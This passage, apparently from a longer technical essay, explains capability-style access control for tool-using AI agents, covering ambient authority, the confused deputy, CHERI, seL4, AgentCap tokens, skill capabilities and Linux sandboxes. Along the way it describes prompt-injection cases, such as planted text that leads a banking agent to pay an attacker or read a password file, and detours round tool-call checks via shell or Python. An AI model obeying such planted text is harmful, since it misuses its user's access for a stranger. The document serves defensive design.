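# Confining tool-using AI agents with capability-style access control

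## Tool-using agents and the idea of a capability

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software that reads files, queries databases, sends email or pays bills as the model directs. Most such agents run with the access of the person or company that started them, so an agent asked to summarise one folder can usually reach every other folder too. Capability-style access control instead limits the agent to an explicit set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource together with the operations its holder may perform on it, and the agent cannot access a resource without a capability for it.

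In computer security, a capability is a reference to a resource that also grants permission to use it. AI researchers usually use the word for something a model is able to do, but only the security sense matters for access control. *Paradigm Regained*, by the computer scientists Miller and Shapiro, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run several programs at once.

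### How an agent calls tools

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to run any tools. That software gives the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a proposed tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as "send money" with a recipient and an amount. The software runs the tool with whatever credentials it holds and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers, but the loop is the same without it.

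Conventional security systems separate choosing an action from deciding whether to allow it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AgentCap* that agents merge the two decisions. An agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so any call the model proposes goes through if the credentials cover it, with no check on whether the task requires it.

This matters more because people other than the user can influence what the model proposes. Tool results come back as text, and the model reads them in the same stream as the user's request. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page, file or tool result that an agent takes as instructions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give the example of a banking agent that reads a transaction record containing an instruction to transfer funds to an attacker. Suppose the user asks only for a summary of last month's spending. The agent fetches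 the transactions, the model reads the planted instruction and proposes a payment, and the software makes it. The attacker only has to write a line of text where the agent will read it, without logging in or stealing a password.

Prompt injection is hard to fix within the model, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which settle in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise the real instructions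 or by marking untrusted passages, but David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be prevented the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He advises using ordinary deterministic code to constrain what the system can do, and planning for a worst case in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

### Ambient authority

The harm in that worst case depends on what the tools can reach, and on an ordinary computer they can reach a great deal. To open a file, a program passes its name, such as "/home/ana/taxes.pdf", to the operating system. The operating system looks up which user account is running the program, checks that account against the file's permissions, and opens the file or refuses. The program needs no credential for that particular file, so it can open any file the account is allowed to open if it knows or guesses the name.

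This kind of access, which a program has because of who runs it and can use just by naming a resource, is called ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for approved people. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the common operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of its user's access, so it could have searched the user's email and sold the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules.

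An agent started from a user's own account is in the same position as Solitaire, except that Solitaire's code is fixed, while the agent's next action depends on what it has just read.

### The access matrix

The usual way to describe who may do what in a computer system is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave it its classic form, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or running program that seeks access. Each column stands for an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet, A(s, o), contains the set of rights that subject s has over object o. Miller and colleagues work through a small example with three users and three Unix files:

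| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

In a real system almost every cell is empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. One option is to store each column with its object, as an access control list. The list for /u/markm/foo would be "Alice: write, Carol: write". The other option is to store each row with its subject, as a capability list, or C-list. Alice's list would be "/etc/passwd: read, /u/markm/foo: write".

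Because both methods store the same table, many people in the field came to regard them as equivalent. Miller and colleagues argue convincingly that this is a myth. The table shows permissions at a single moment and leaves out how subjects refer to objects and how the entries change, and the two methods differ in both respects.

An access control list keeps permissions with the file, so a program has to identify the file it wants by name, and anyone can write down a name. An entry in a C-list both identifies the file and permits access to it, so a program that holds the entry doesn't need the name.

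The methods also differ in what counts as a subject. An access control list must name its subjects, and nobody can keep such lists up to date for processes that start and stop every second. Systems that use these lists therefore name user accounts instead, and treat every program Alice runs as Alice. A capability system can give each running process its own permissions. This may be the most useful difference for agents, because one person can run an agent that summarises mail and another that pays bills without the two sharing any permissions.

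Most computers already contain something close to a C-list. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) records the open file in a table it keeps for that process and returns a small number, such as 3, called a file descriptor. The program uses this number whenever it reads or writes the file. The program cannot alter the kernel's table, so inventing a number gives it no new access, and in another process the number 3 may refer to a different file or to none. In capability terms, the file descriptor is a handle, the local name a program uses for a capability it holds.

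Miller and Shapiro show what this changes with two commands that copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names and has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, the program needs access to every file the user can open. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, opens both files first and passes "cat" two file descriptors. Those two are all that "cat" needs, but on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the user's full access, which a capability system would take away.

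Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors to be almost, but not quite, capabilities. Processes pass file descriptors to one another through a Unix socket, and an access control list determines who may use that socket.

### How a program comes to hold a capability

If names confer nothing, a program must get its capabilities from somewhere. In the object-capability model, which Miller and colleagues regard as the true form of the idea, every file, service and running program is an object, and objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

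- Initial conditions: it held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created another object, and the act of creation gave it the only reference to the new one.
- Endowment: its creator gave it some of the creator's own references at birth.
- Introduction: an object that held references to both parties sent it a message containing the reference.

A single task can involve most of these. The software that launches an agent endows it with a handle to one project folder. The agent creates a report in that folder and gets a handle to the report by parenthood. It then passes that handle to a second agent for proofreading. This is an introduction, and it is possible only because the first agent already has a channel to the second.

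Miller and Shapiro sum up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, the objects can never create one themselves. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious email can contain the full path of the payroll file. An agent with ambient authority needs only that path to open the file, but under the object-capability rules the path is just text and doesn't give the agent access.

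The protection is weaker when a capability is represented as data. Agents often call tools on other machines, where the practical form of a capability is a capability token, which is signed data that a gateway can verify. The signature prevents forgery but not copying. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, lists among its threats an attacker who steals a credential from an agent or tool and replays it from elsewhere. AgentCap binds each token to one agent and one session, so no other agent can use a copy.

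### Narrowing, withdrawing and checking access

Most of these designs aim for least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, gives two reasons for it. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason depends on the program being hostile, so the principle applies equally to an agent that makes a mistake and one that an attacker has misled.

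Attenuation means deriving a new capability that allows less than the original. For example, the holder of a read-and-write handle to a file can make a read-only handle and pass it on. When one agent delegates to another in AgentCap, the new token covers the same action and resource as the original. Its lifetime and call budget cannot exceed those of the original, and it must permit fewer further delegations, so every chain of delegation eventually ends.

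Revocation means making a capability stop working after it has been handed out. Capability systems can do this, although critics maintained for years that they could not, because nobody can delete an entry from another program's list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues describe a method that dates from 1974. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob her access to a file. She gives him a reference to a small forwarding object, which relays his requests to the file, and she keeps the ability to turn the relay off. When she turns it off, Bob still holds his reference, but neither he nor anyone he passed it to can use it to reach the file.

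A reference monitor is a component outside the agent that every access must pass through and that can refuse access. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard at the door. Their principle of complete mediation requires the guard to check every access, and they are suspicious of systems that save time by remembering earlier answers, since permissions may have changed in the meantime. AgentCap places such a gateway between the agent and its tools. Its designers assume that an attacker cannot bypass the gateway, and its security depends heavily on that assumption. The assumption fails if the agent can also run shell commands with the user's credentials, because those commands do not pass through the gateway.

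### The confused deputy

Limiting a program to the access it needs does not prevent every misuse, because someone else may want to use that access through the program. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file called STAT in SYSX, so Hardy's team gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and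 the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to request this, and it could not refuse to write in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access there. Blocking the name BILL would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The team added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using its own permission or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two such roles, and things other than files also needed protecting. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

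He concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and could not keep their permissions apart. He called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that has legitimate access and is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks that access. He proposed giving the compiler a capability for the statistics file and having the customer supply a capability for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file, so typing its name would achieve nothing.

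An agent that reads untrusted text while holding its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's access, but strangers write some of the text that shapes its next action, and nothing in the loop prevents that text from directing how the access is used. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that induce agents to leak data, makes the same comparison. It notes that in the traditional cases it is unclear which master the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the master wanted, because the model cannot reliably tell the user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page.

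The user can also be the one who exploits the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. In the access matrix, A(employee, salaries) is empty while A(agent, salaries) contains "read", and the agent answers using its own permission instead of the employee's. This is very close to what happened at Tymshare, and Hardy's solution fits it well. If the agent must use capabilities that the employee supplies, the query fails.

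Injection is harder to prevent. The banking agent's user has the right to send money, so an agent limited to the user's access can still pay the attacker. Miller and colleagues noted that a deputy stays safe only while it uses each capability for the purpose for which it was given. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer makes that choice once, in code, by assigning one handle to statistics and another to debugging. A language model makes the choice again at every step, after reading whatever the last tool returned, which is presumably why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers would then hold no handle to the bank account, so nothing in the mail could make it pay anyone.

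Designers of capability-style confinement for agents disagree about where to enforce the limits. Some put them in the handle, which carries its own bounds and rights. Others rely on the operating system, which can restrict a running program whatever code the model writes. A gateway can also check the arguments of each call as it is made, or the agent can write its actions in a programming language strict enough for a checker to reject unsafe code before it runs. The four approaches differ in how long access should last, how to set limits for an agent that may act differently on two runs of the same task, who should write those limits, and how much harm an agent can still do within them.

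## Handles that carry an identifier, bounds and rights

Supporters of handles hold that every request should carry its own authority. Before an agent starts, the software around it decides which resources the task needs and gives the agent a capability for each one. The agent can use only those capabilities, so a file path or an account number in a hostile email gives it no access. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, calls the principle "no designation without authority", meaning that a reference to a resource and the right to use it should always go together.

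### Passing an open resource instead of a name

Of the two copy commands described earlier, "cp" receives file names, while "cat" receives files that the shell has already opened. Miller and Shapiro compare "cat" to a function call, where the caller works out what each argument refers to before the function begins. They also point out that trimming the permissions of "cp" can't fix it, because it must be able to open any file the user might name.

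Many agent tools work like "cp". A file-reading tool, for example, usually takes a path as text, so it needs access to every path the user might want. The model fills in the path after reading the text in its context. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract, and someone has hidden a line in it that gives the path to a file of saved passwords and tells the agent to read it. The model can copy that path into its next call, and the tool will open the file.

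As with "cat", the software around the agent opens the contract when the user selects it and gives the model a handle, say "h1". The tool now accepts only handles. The model may still follow the hidden line, but it has no way to express a request for the password file.

Ordinary operating systems already support access both by path and by handle. Miller and Shapiro observe that capability systems differ from them more by removing access by path than by elaborating access by handle. Likewise, a developer who adds an agent tool that takes handles but keeps the one that takes paths gains almost nothing.

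Handles are somewhat inconvenient because somebody has to choose the resources in advance. A user who asks an agent to find last year's contract with a supplier can't select a file that nobody has found yet. One solution is to give the agent a handle to the contracts folder and have the folder return a new handle for each file inside it. The agent can then search only that folder, though this still gives it access to more files than the task needs.

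### The parts of a handle

A handle is only a short local name, so the model can see it or repeat it without harm. The limits belong to the capability behind it, which needs at least four pieces of information:

- An identifier, which picks out one resource, such as a particular table in a particular database.
- Bounds, which state how much of the resource the capability covers, or how much use the agent may make of it.
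- Rights, which list the operations the agent may perform.
- An expiry time, after which the capability stops working.

A reference monitor looks up the capability each time the agent makes a request. For a handle h, an operation o, a target x and a time t, its check is:

permit(h, o, x, t) if and only if live(h, t) and x ∈ bounds(h) and o ∈ rights(h)

The monitor refuses a request unless the handle is live, the target lies within the handle's bounds and the operation is among its rights. A handle is live if the agent holds it, nobody has revoked it and it has not expired.

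The formula leaves out who started the agent and why the model made the request. The check is therefore predictable, because no wording in an email can change its result. But the monitor also can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one an attacker planted if both fall within the limits.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a delivery company starts an agent at 14:00 to look into complaints about damaged parcels, and gives it two handles. The handle "db1" refers to the orders table in the company's database. Its bounds are rows 1 to 10,000, and its only right is to read them. The handle "cam1" refers to the camera above the loading bay. Its bounds are five still images, and its only right is to take them. Both handles expire at 14:10.

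| Time | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | Read rows 200 to 450 through db1 | Permit | Live, within bounds, and reading is allowed |
| 14:02 | Read rows 9,900 to 10,100 through db1 | Refuse | The last 100 rows are out of bounds |
| 14:03 | Delete row 300 through db1 | Refuse | The only right is to read |
| 14:04 | Take a still image through cam1 | Permit | This is the first of five |
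| 14:05 | Record video through cam1 | Refuse | The only right is to take still images |
| 14:08 | Take a sixth still image through cam1 | Refuse | The agent has used all five |
| 14:11 | Read row 200 through db1 | Refuse | The handle expired at 14:10 |

The 14:02 request fails completely, although 101 of the rows are within bounds. A monitor could instead return those rows, but the agent might then mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

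The range of rows is fixed, so the monitor can check a request against it by comparing numbers. To enforce the image limit, the monitor must count the images the agent has already received. If two requests arrive together when one image remains, the monitor must update the count before it considers the second request, or the agent gets six images, one over the limit.

If a complaint contains the words "now read the payroll table", the agent cannot make that request because it has no handle for the table. This protection depends on what kind of requests the database tool accepts. Requests are easy to check if the tool takes row numbers, but much harder if it takes free-form database queries, because the text of a query sent through "db1" could name the payroll table. The tool would have to reject that query or run it under a database account that can read only the permitted rows. Otherwise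 the agent could reach the table just by naming it, as "cp" can with files.

### CHERI puts the limits in the pointer

Limits are useful only if the program they apply to cannot change them. Hardware designers have worked on this problem in memory. A program refers to a place in memory with a pointer, which on an ordinary processor is just an integer. If a bug or an attacker changes the integer, the program reads or writes somewhere else. This kind of error has caused a large share of known security holes.

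CHERI, a processor design from the research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge, replaces integer pointers with capabilities. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a capability on a 64-bit machine takes up 128 bits, twice the size of a normal pointer. The capability contains an address, the lower and upper bounds of the memory it covers, and permissions for actions such as reading, writing and running code. A one-bit tag records whether the capability is valid.

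The tag prevents forgery. The processor keeps it apart from ordinary memory, and software cannot set it directly. When a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored capability, the processor clears the tag, and any later attempt to use that capability to reach memory causes a hardware exception. If an attacker sends a program the exact 128 bits of a valid capability over a network, they arrive without a tag, so the program cannot use them to reach memory.

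RISC-V International (2024) has drafted a CHERI specification for the open processor standard it maintains. The processor checks that every byte of an access is within bounds, meaning that its address A satisfies base ≤ A < top. An access that runs even partly past the end fails, as the 14:02 request did. The machine typically starts with root capabilities that cover all of memory with every permission, and every other capability comes from narrowing these.

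A program that holds a capability for a 1,000-byte block can therefore derive one that covers 100 bytes in the middle, remove permission to write, and pass the result to a library that it doesn't trust. The library cannot widen it again. Watson and colleagues explain that some instructions cannot even express an increase. For example, the instruction that changes permissions combines the old ones with a new set using a bitwise AND, which can only remove permissions. The processor stores bounds in a compressed form and cannot represent every range exactly, so one instruction may round a requested range up, but the result must still stay within the original capability's bounds.

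CHERI also follows the principle of intentional use, under which a program that holds several rights should state explicitly which one it is using, so that it doesn't exercise the wrong one by accident. This is intended to defend against confused deputies. An agent that has to write "db1" or "cam1" in every call nominally satisfies the principle, but the protection is weaker because planted text can also mention "db1".

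CHERI protects memory, which doesn't by itself limit an agent's tool calls. It could stop a malformed PDF from exploiting a bug in the agent's document reader and taking over the whole program, but it couldn't stop the agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger, because the program would use the same valid pointers as for any other email.

Few agents run on CHERI hardware. The editors of the CHERI specification for RISC-V now expect only limited changes to it. CHERIoT, a variant for small embedded devices, reached version 1.0 in November 2025, and the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* describes partner companies as bringing products to market. For agents, CHERI is mainly a precedent, showing that bounds, rights and narrowing can work at processor speed on every access.

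### seL4 keeps the capabilities in the kernel

The seL4 microkernel takes another approach, in which programs never access their capabilities directly. A microkernel contains only the code that must have full control of the hardware. Heiser, one of seL4's developers, estimates its size at around 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million for the Linux kernel. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside the microkernel as ordinary programs.

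The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) describes capabilities that each refer to one kernel object, such as a thread. The kernel stores them in tables of slots, and a program refers to a capability by the address of its slot. This works like a Unix file descriptor, except that nearly every system call in seL4 uses a capability, so programs have no other way to reach kernel objects. The kernel checks whether the capability allows the requested operation and immediately aborts the call if it doesn't. Because the kernel holds the capabilities, it doesn't need a hardware tag or a signature to protect them.

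A program can "mint" a copy of a capability with fewer rights, never with more, and send it to another program. The kernel records which capability each copy came from. When the owner revokes the original's descendants, the kernel removes all of them, including those now held by other programs.

Some seL4 capabilities limit how much the holder can use a resource, as the camera handle does. One version of the kernel has capabilities for processor time, each with a budget that renews after a set period. Heiser's example is a network driver with a budget of 3 microseconds in every 10 microseconds. The driver can run often enough to respond quickly, but it can never take more than 30% of the processor. A developer could similarly limit an agent's calls per hour instead of setting a fixed total.

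Heiser also describes a situation much like an agent's. A user has downloaded a program she doesn't trust and wants it to process one file without reaching her others. In a capability system, she gives it a capability to read that file and another to write an output file, and it can access nothing else. He argues that Linux has no clean way to do this, and that containers are a workaround.

Capabilities also let a system designer insert a check without the program detecting it. The designer gives the program a capability that looks like access to a file but leads to a monitor, which holds the real file capability. The monitor examines each request, carries out the valid ones and ignores the rest. A gateway between an agent and its tools has the same structure.

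Unusually for an operating system kernel, seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification, and further proofs that a correctly configured system prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that the specification means what its writers intended and that the proof checker is sound. They don't yet cover timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take.

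seL4 was also tested in practice. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers used it to rebuild the mission computer of a Boeing autonomous helicopter. Professional attackers had easily broken into the original, which ran on Linux. In the rebuilt version, they could take over a Linux system that ran the camera software, but they could not get from there into anything else. This is Heiser's account of his partners' work, but the result is what we would expect from the design.

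seL4 is limited as a way to confine agents because its objects are things such as threads, pieces of memory and communication channels, not bank accounts or email messages. If an agent has a capability for a channel to a mail server, the kernel will let it send that server any message. seL4 can ensure that the agent's only channel leads to a gateway, but the gateway still has to filter the emails.

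### AgentCap puts the limits in a signed token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply capabilities to the tool calls themselves. In AgentCap, a capability is a signed token with thirteen fields. Three identify the token, the agent and the session. Three more specify the action, the resource and a declared intent such as "pay_bill". Another three set the issue time, the expiry time and a call budget. The remaining four record the agent's trust score, the prerequisites, the groups of permissions that the agent must not combine, and a reference to the audit log.

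A handle is a signed token with fields for its identifier, bounds, rights and expiry. The signature serves the same purpose as the tag in CHERI. Anyone can read the token, but changing a field makes the signature invalid. A signature cannot protect a running total, so the gateway tracks how many calls remain.

One of AgentCap's example policies governs a tool for sending money. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an electricity bill. The model proposes a call to the tool and declares the intent "pay_bill". A wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to a policy engine, which issues a token only if all of the following are true:

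- AgentCap has not cut the agent off because of earlier behaviour.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, here the recipient, have an acceptable origin.
- The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough, which for this tool means at least 0.8.
- The agent already holds the prerequisites, here a valid token for reading the account balance in the same session.
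- The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

The resulting token is good for one call within 30 seconds. The agent presents it to the gateway with the call. The gateway verifies the signature, then checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource match. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call to the server that runs the tool. If the policy engine refuses, it records the reason and returns it to the agent, which can try an authorised alternative.

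The declared intent offers limited protection because the model supplies it. A model compromised by a prompt injection can declare "pay_bill" while it pays a thief. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the intent only to tie the token to one of the purposes the policy allows, not as evidence of good behaviour.

AgentCap also differs from the "cat" example in when it grants access. The shell opens both files before "cat" reads anything, so nothing in the files can influence which ones it gets. AgentCap issues each token after the model has proposed a call, and hostile text may already have shaped the proposal. Most of the security therefore comes from the policy engine's decision, which the token carries safely to the gateway. The token has no fields for the recipient or the amount. The resource in the example, "bank_account/transfers", covers every transfer from the account,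 so the recipient has to be checked before the engine issues the token.

Issuing and verifying tokens adds negligible delay. Over 10,000 runs, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median time of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one. The total is about 0.15 milliseconds, while a language model often needs a second or more to propose a tool call. Verifying a token that had passed through three levels of delegation took 151.4 microseconds, and every operation they measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

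### What delegation can narrow

An agent that delegates part of its task also has to pass on some of its access. AgentCap lets it derive a child token from its own. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent's action, resource, call budget, expiry time and number of further delegations allowed, and a′ to d′ are the child's, the rule is:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The policy must also contain a rule that allows the delegating agent's type to delegate to the recipient's type. Each agent signs the token it passes on. When the last agent in the chain makes a call, the gateway traces its token back to the original, checking every signature, every limit and whether anyone has revoked a link. It repeats these checks on every call instead of relying on earlier results.

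Because of the equals signs, an AgentCap agent with a token for all transfers can't derive one for transfers to the electricity company alone, whereas a CHERI program with access to 1,000 bytes can pass on access to 100 of them. An AgentCap agent that needs to hand over a smaller resource can do so only if the policy already defines that resource. This keeps the check simple, since the gateway only checks whether two names are identical, not whether one resource lies inside another. But it also gives up much of the benefit of attenuation, because limiting a helper to part of a resource is usually more useful than limiting how long it has access to the whole.

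The rule for budgets has a subtler gap because it compares each child with its parent separately. A supervisor with five calls left could give three workers five calls each without breaking the rule. To keep the total at five, the gateway would have to charge every worker's calls to the supervisor's budget as well.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation in controlled scenarios. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another scenario, it issued only the four capabilities that a task required, where an agent with ambient authority would have had all eight. Nine attempts is a small number, and the system's designers chose them. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker looking for cases the rules don't cover.

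Delegation rules also govern only part of what agents can do for one another. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can access directly, from authority, which includes what it can achieve through others. If Alice can read a file and Bob can't, Bob can still learn its contents from copies Alice sends him. In AgentCap, a message from one agent to another transfers no right to call a tool, but it can include anything the first agent has read.

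### A formal definition for agent skills

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines capabilities mathematically. A skill is an extension, often written by a third party, that an agent can install to search the web, handle files or use some other service. Skills often run with all of the agent's access, which is a security problem. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

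Bhardwaj defines a skill capability as a pair c = (r, ℓ), where r is a type of resource and ℓ is a level of access. The eight types are file system, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database. The four levels are ordered NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN, and each includes those below it. A skill declares a set of these pairs, and it may take an action that requires (r, ℓ) only if the set contains a pair (r, ℓ′) with ℓ ≤ ℓ′. For instance, a skill that has declared (file system, WRITE) may read a file, which requires (file system, READ).

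When one skill calls another, the second can have at most the first one's access level for each type of resource, so access cannot increase along a chain of calls.

The definition is clean, but it is much coarser than the handles in the worked example. It has no bounds. The handle "db1" would become (database, READ), which covers every row of every table, and "cam1" has no equivalent because cameras are not among the eight types. The ladder also rules out some sensible limits. A skill that writes to a log and should never read it can't have write access alone. The designs in this section compare as follows:

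| Design | Where the limits are | What a derived capability can narrow |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI | In the pointer, with a hardware tag | Memory range and permissions |
| seL4 | In tables that the kernel holds | Rights over an object |
| AgentCap | In a signed token | Calls, time and further delegations |
| Skill capabilities | In the skill's declaration | Access level for each type of resource |

Bhardwaj proves that no skill can exceed its declared capabilities, provided that a sandbox removes all ambient authority, makes capabilities unforgeable and checks every action. But this result nearly restates its conditions, and he presents the sandbox as a design for future work, since nobody has built it yet. His program, SkillFortify, only checks skills before installation, comparing what each appears to need with what it declares. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it flagged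 none of the harmless ones, and its reported score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. He notes that a skill that builds its commands while running may escape this kind of check, so the unbuilt sandbox would have to catch it.

### No route around the monitor

Every guarantee in this section depends on the agent having no way to reach a resource except through the monitor. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make this assumption for AgentCap, and they also trust the policy engine, the wrapper, the gateway, the signing keys and the connections between them. Bhardwaj assumes that a skill in the sandbox can reach nothing outside its declared capabilities unless it holds a capability that lets it escape. He calls this the perfect sandbox assumption and models it on the assumption of unbreakable encryption in proofs about security protocols.

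Shell access defeats Bhardwaj's check in the same way that it defeats AgentCap's gateway. Running a shell command requires (shell, WRITE). Suppose a skill has declared only that, and runs a command that prints the user's tax return. The monitor correctly permits the request to run a command. But if the shell runs with the user's full access, it opens the file, and the skill has read it without holding (file system, READ). A monitor that checks only the agent's own requests can't prevent this, so something also has to restrict the programs that the agent starts.

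The tool itself can also provide a way around the monitor. An MCP server describes each tool's inputs and outputs, but Bhardwaj points out that it doesn't declare what access the tools need, so a server that offers file search may also be able to run shell commands. A handle limits which tools the agent can call and how often, but not what a tool does once called. If the search server runs with broad access and has a flaw, an attacker may be able to exploit it with a request that the gateway correctly approved.

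Handles therefore need a layer beneath them that applies to whole programs, whatever code those programs run. On an ordinary computer, the operating system provides this layer.

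## Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

To fix one bug, a coding agent may write a test, start a test runner, install a missing package and run a throwaway script. A gateway can check a command the agent issues, but not the requests made by the programs that command starts. Supporters of sandboxes conclude that the operating system must enforce the limit. Every program needs the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, so a limit enforced there also applies to programs that nobody foresaw.

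A sandbox limits the files, network, processes and devices a running program can reach. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, warns in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers get around checks on tool calls by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one. For example, if an agent may run Python but not the download program "curl", a short Python script can download the same file.

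An operating-system sandbox stops such detours. If a sandbox had excluded the tax return in the previous section's example, the kernel would have blocked the shell, and any process the shell started, from opening the file.

### How Linux confines a command

A program opens a file or a connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux lets a process permanently give up part of its access. The software around an agent can therefore start a new process and have it restrict itself before it runs the model's command.

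Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, restricts access by resource. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the official documentation, gives its goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole filesystem. The process takes these steps:

1. It creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action the ruleset covers, such as reading files, writing files and connecting over the network. Landlock will deny every action of these kinds unless a rule allows it.
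2. It adds rules. A file rule picks out a folder and the actions allowed on everything inside it, such as reading and running programs in "/usr".
3. It sets a flag called "no_new_privs", so that it can't regain access by starting a program that always runs as the administrator.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.
5. It runs the model's command.

After step 4, nothing can remove the ruleset, and every process that the command starts inherits it. A process can add further rulesets, but only to restrict itself more. If U is the set of actions that the user's account permits, and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of actions that each ruleset leaves open, the process can perform only the actions in:

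U ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Sandboxes enforced by the operating system apply attenuation to a whole process instead of a single handle. Landlock's network rules are cruder than its file rules because they specify port numbers, not websites. A rule that allows connections to port 443, which secure websites use, allows them to every such site.

Seccomp, an older kernel feature, filters system calls. A process installs a small program, called a filter, that the kernel runs on each later call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns the action the kernel should take, such as allowing the call, returning an error or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter.

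A seccomp filter can't tell one file from another. When a program asks to open "/home/ana/taxes.pdf", it passes the memory address where that text is stored, and the filter can't read what is at that address. This restriction is deliberate, since otherwise a program could change the text between the check and the opening of the file. Seccomp is therefore good for refusing whole kinds of request, such as creating network connections. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for building one.

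Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Landlock on Linux to restrict its access to files and seccomp to block its access to the network. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex now uses seccomp with a program called bubblewrap and keeps Landlock for machines where bubblewrap doesn't work.

Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the filesystem. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, quotes the central instruction, which mounts the whole disk as read-only and then mounts the working folder again, in the same place, as writable. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an unofficial guide to the code, explains that Codex has to start bubblewrap before setting "no_new_privs", because the flag can stop bubblewrap from working. Codex then sets the flag inside the new view, installs the seccomp filter and replaces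 itself with the model's command.

### Seatbelt, and a failed attempt on Windows

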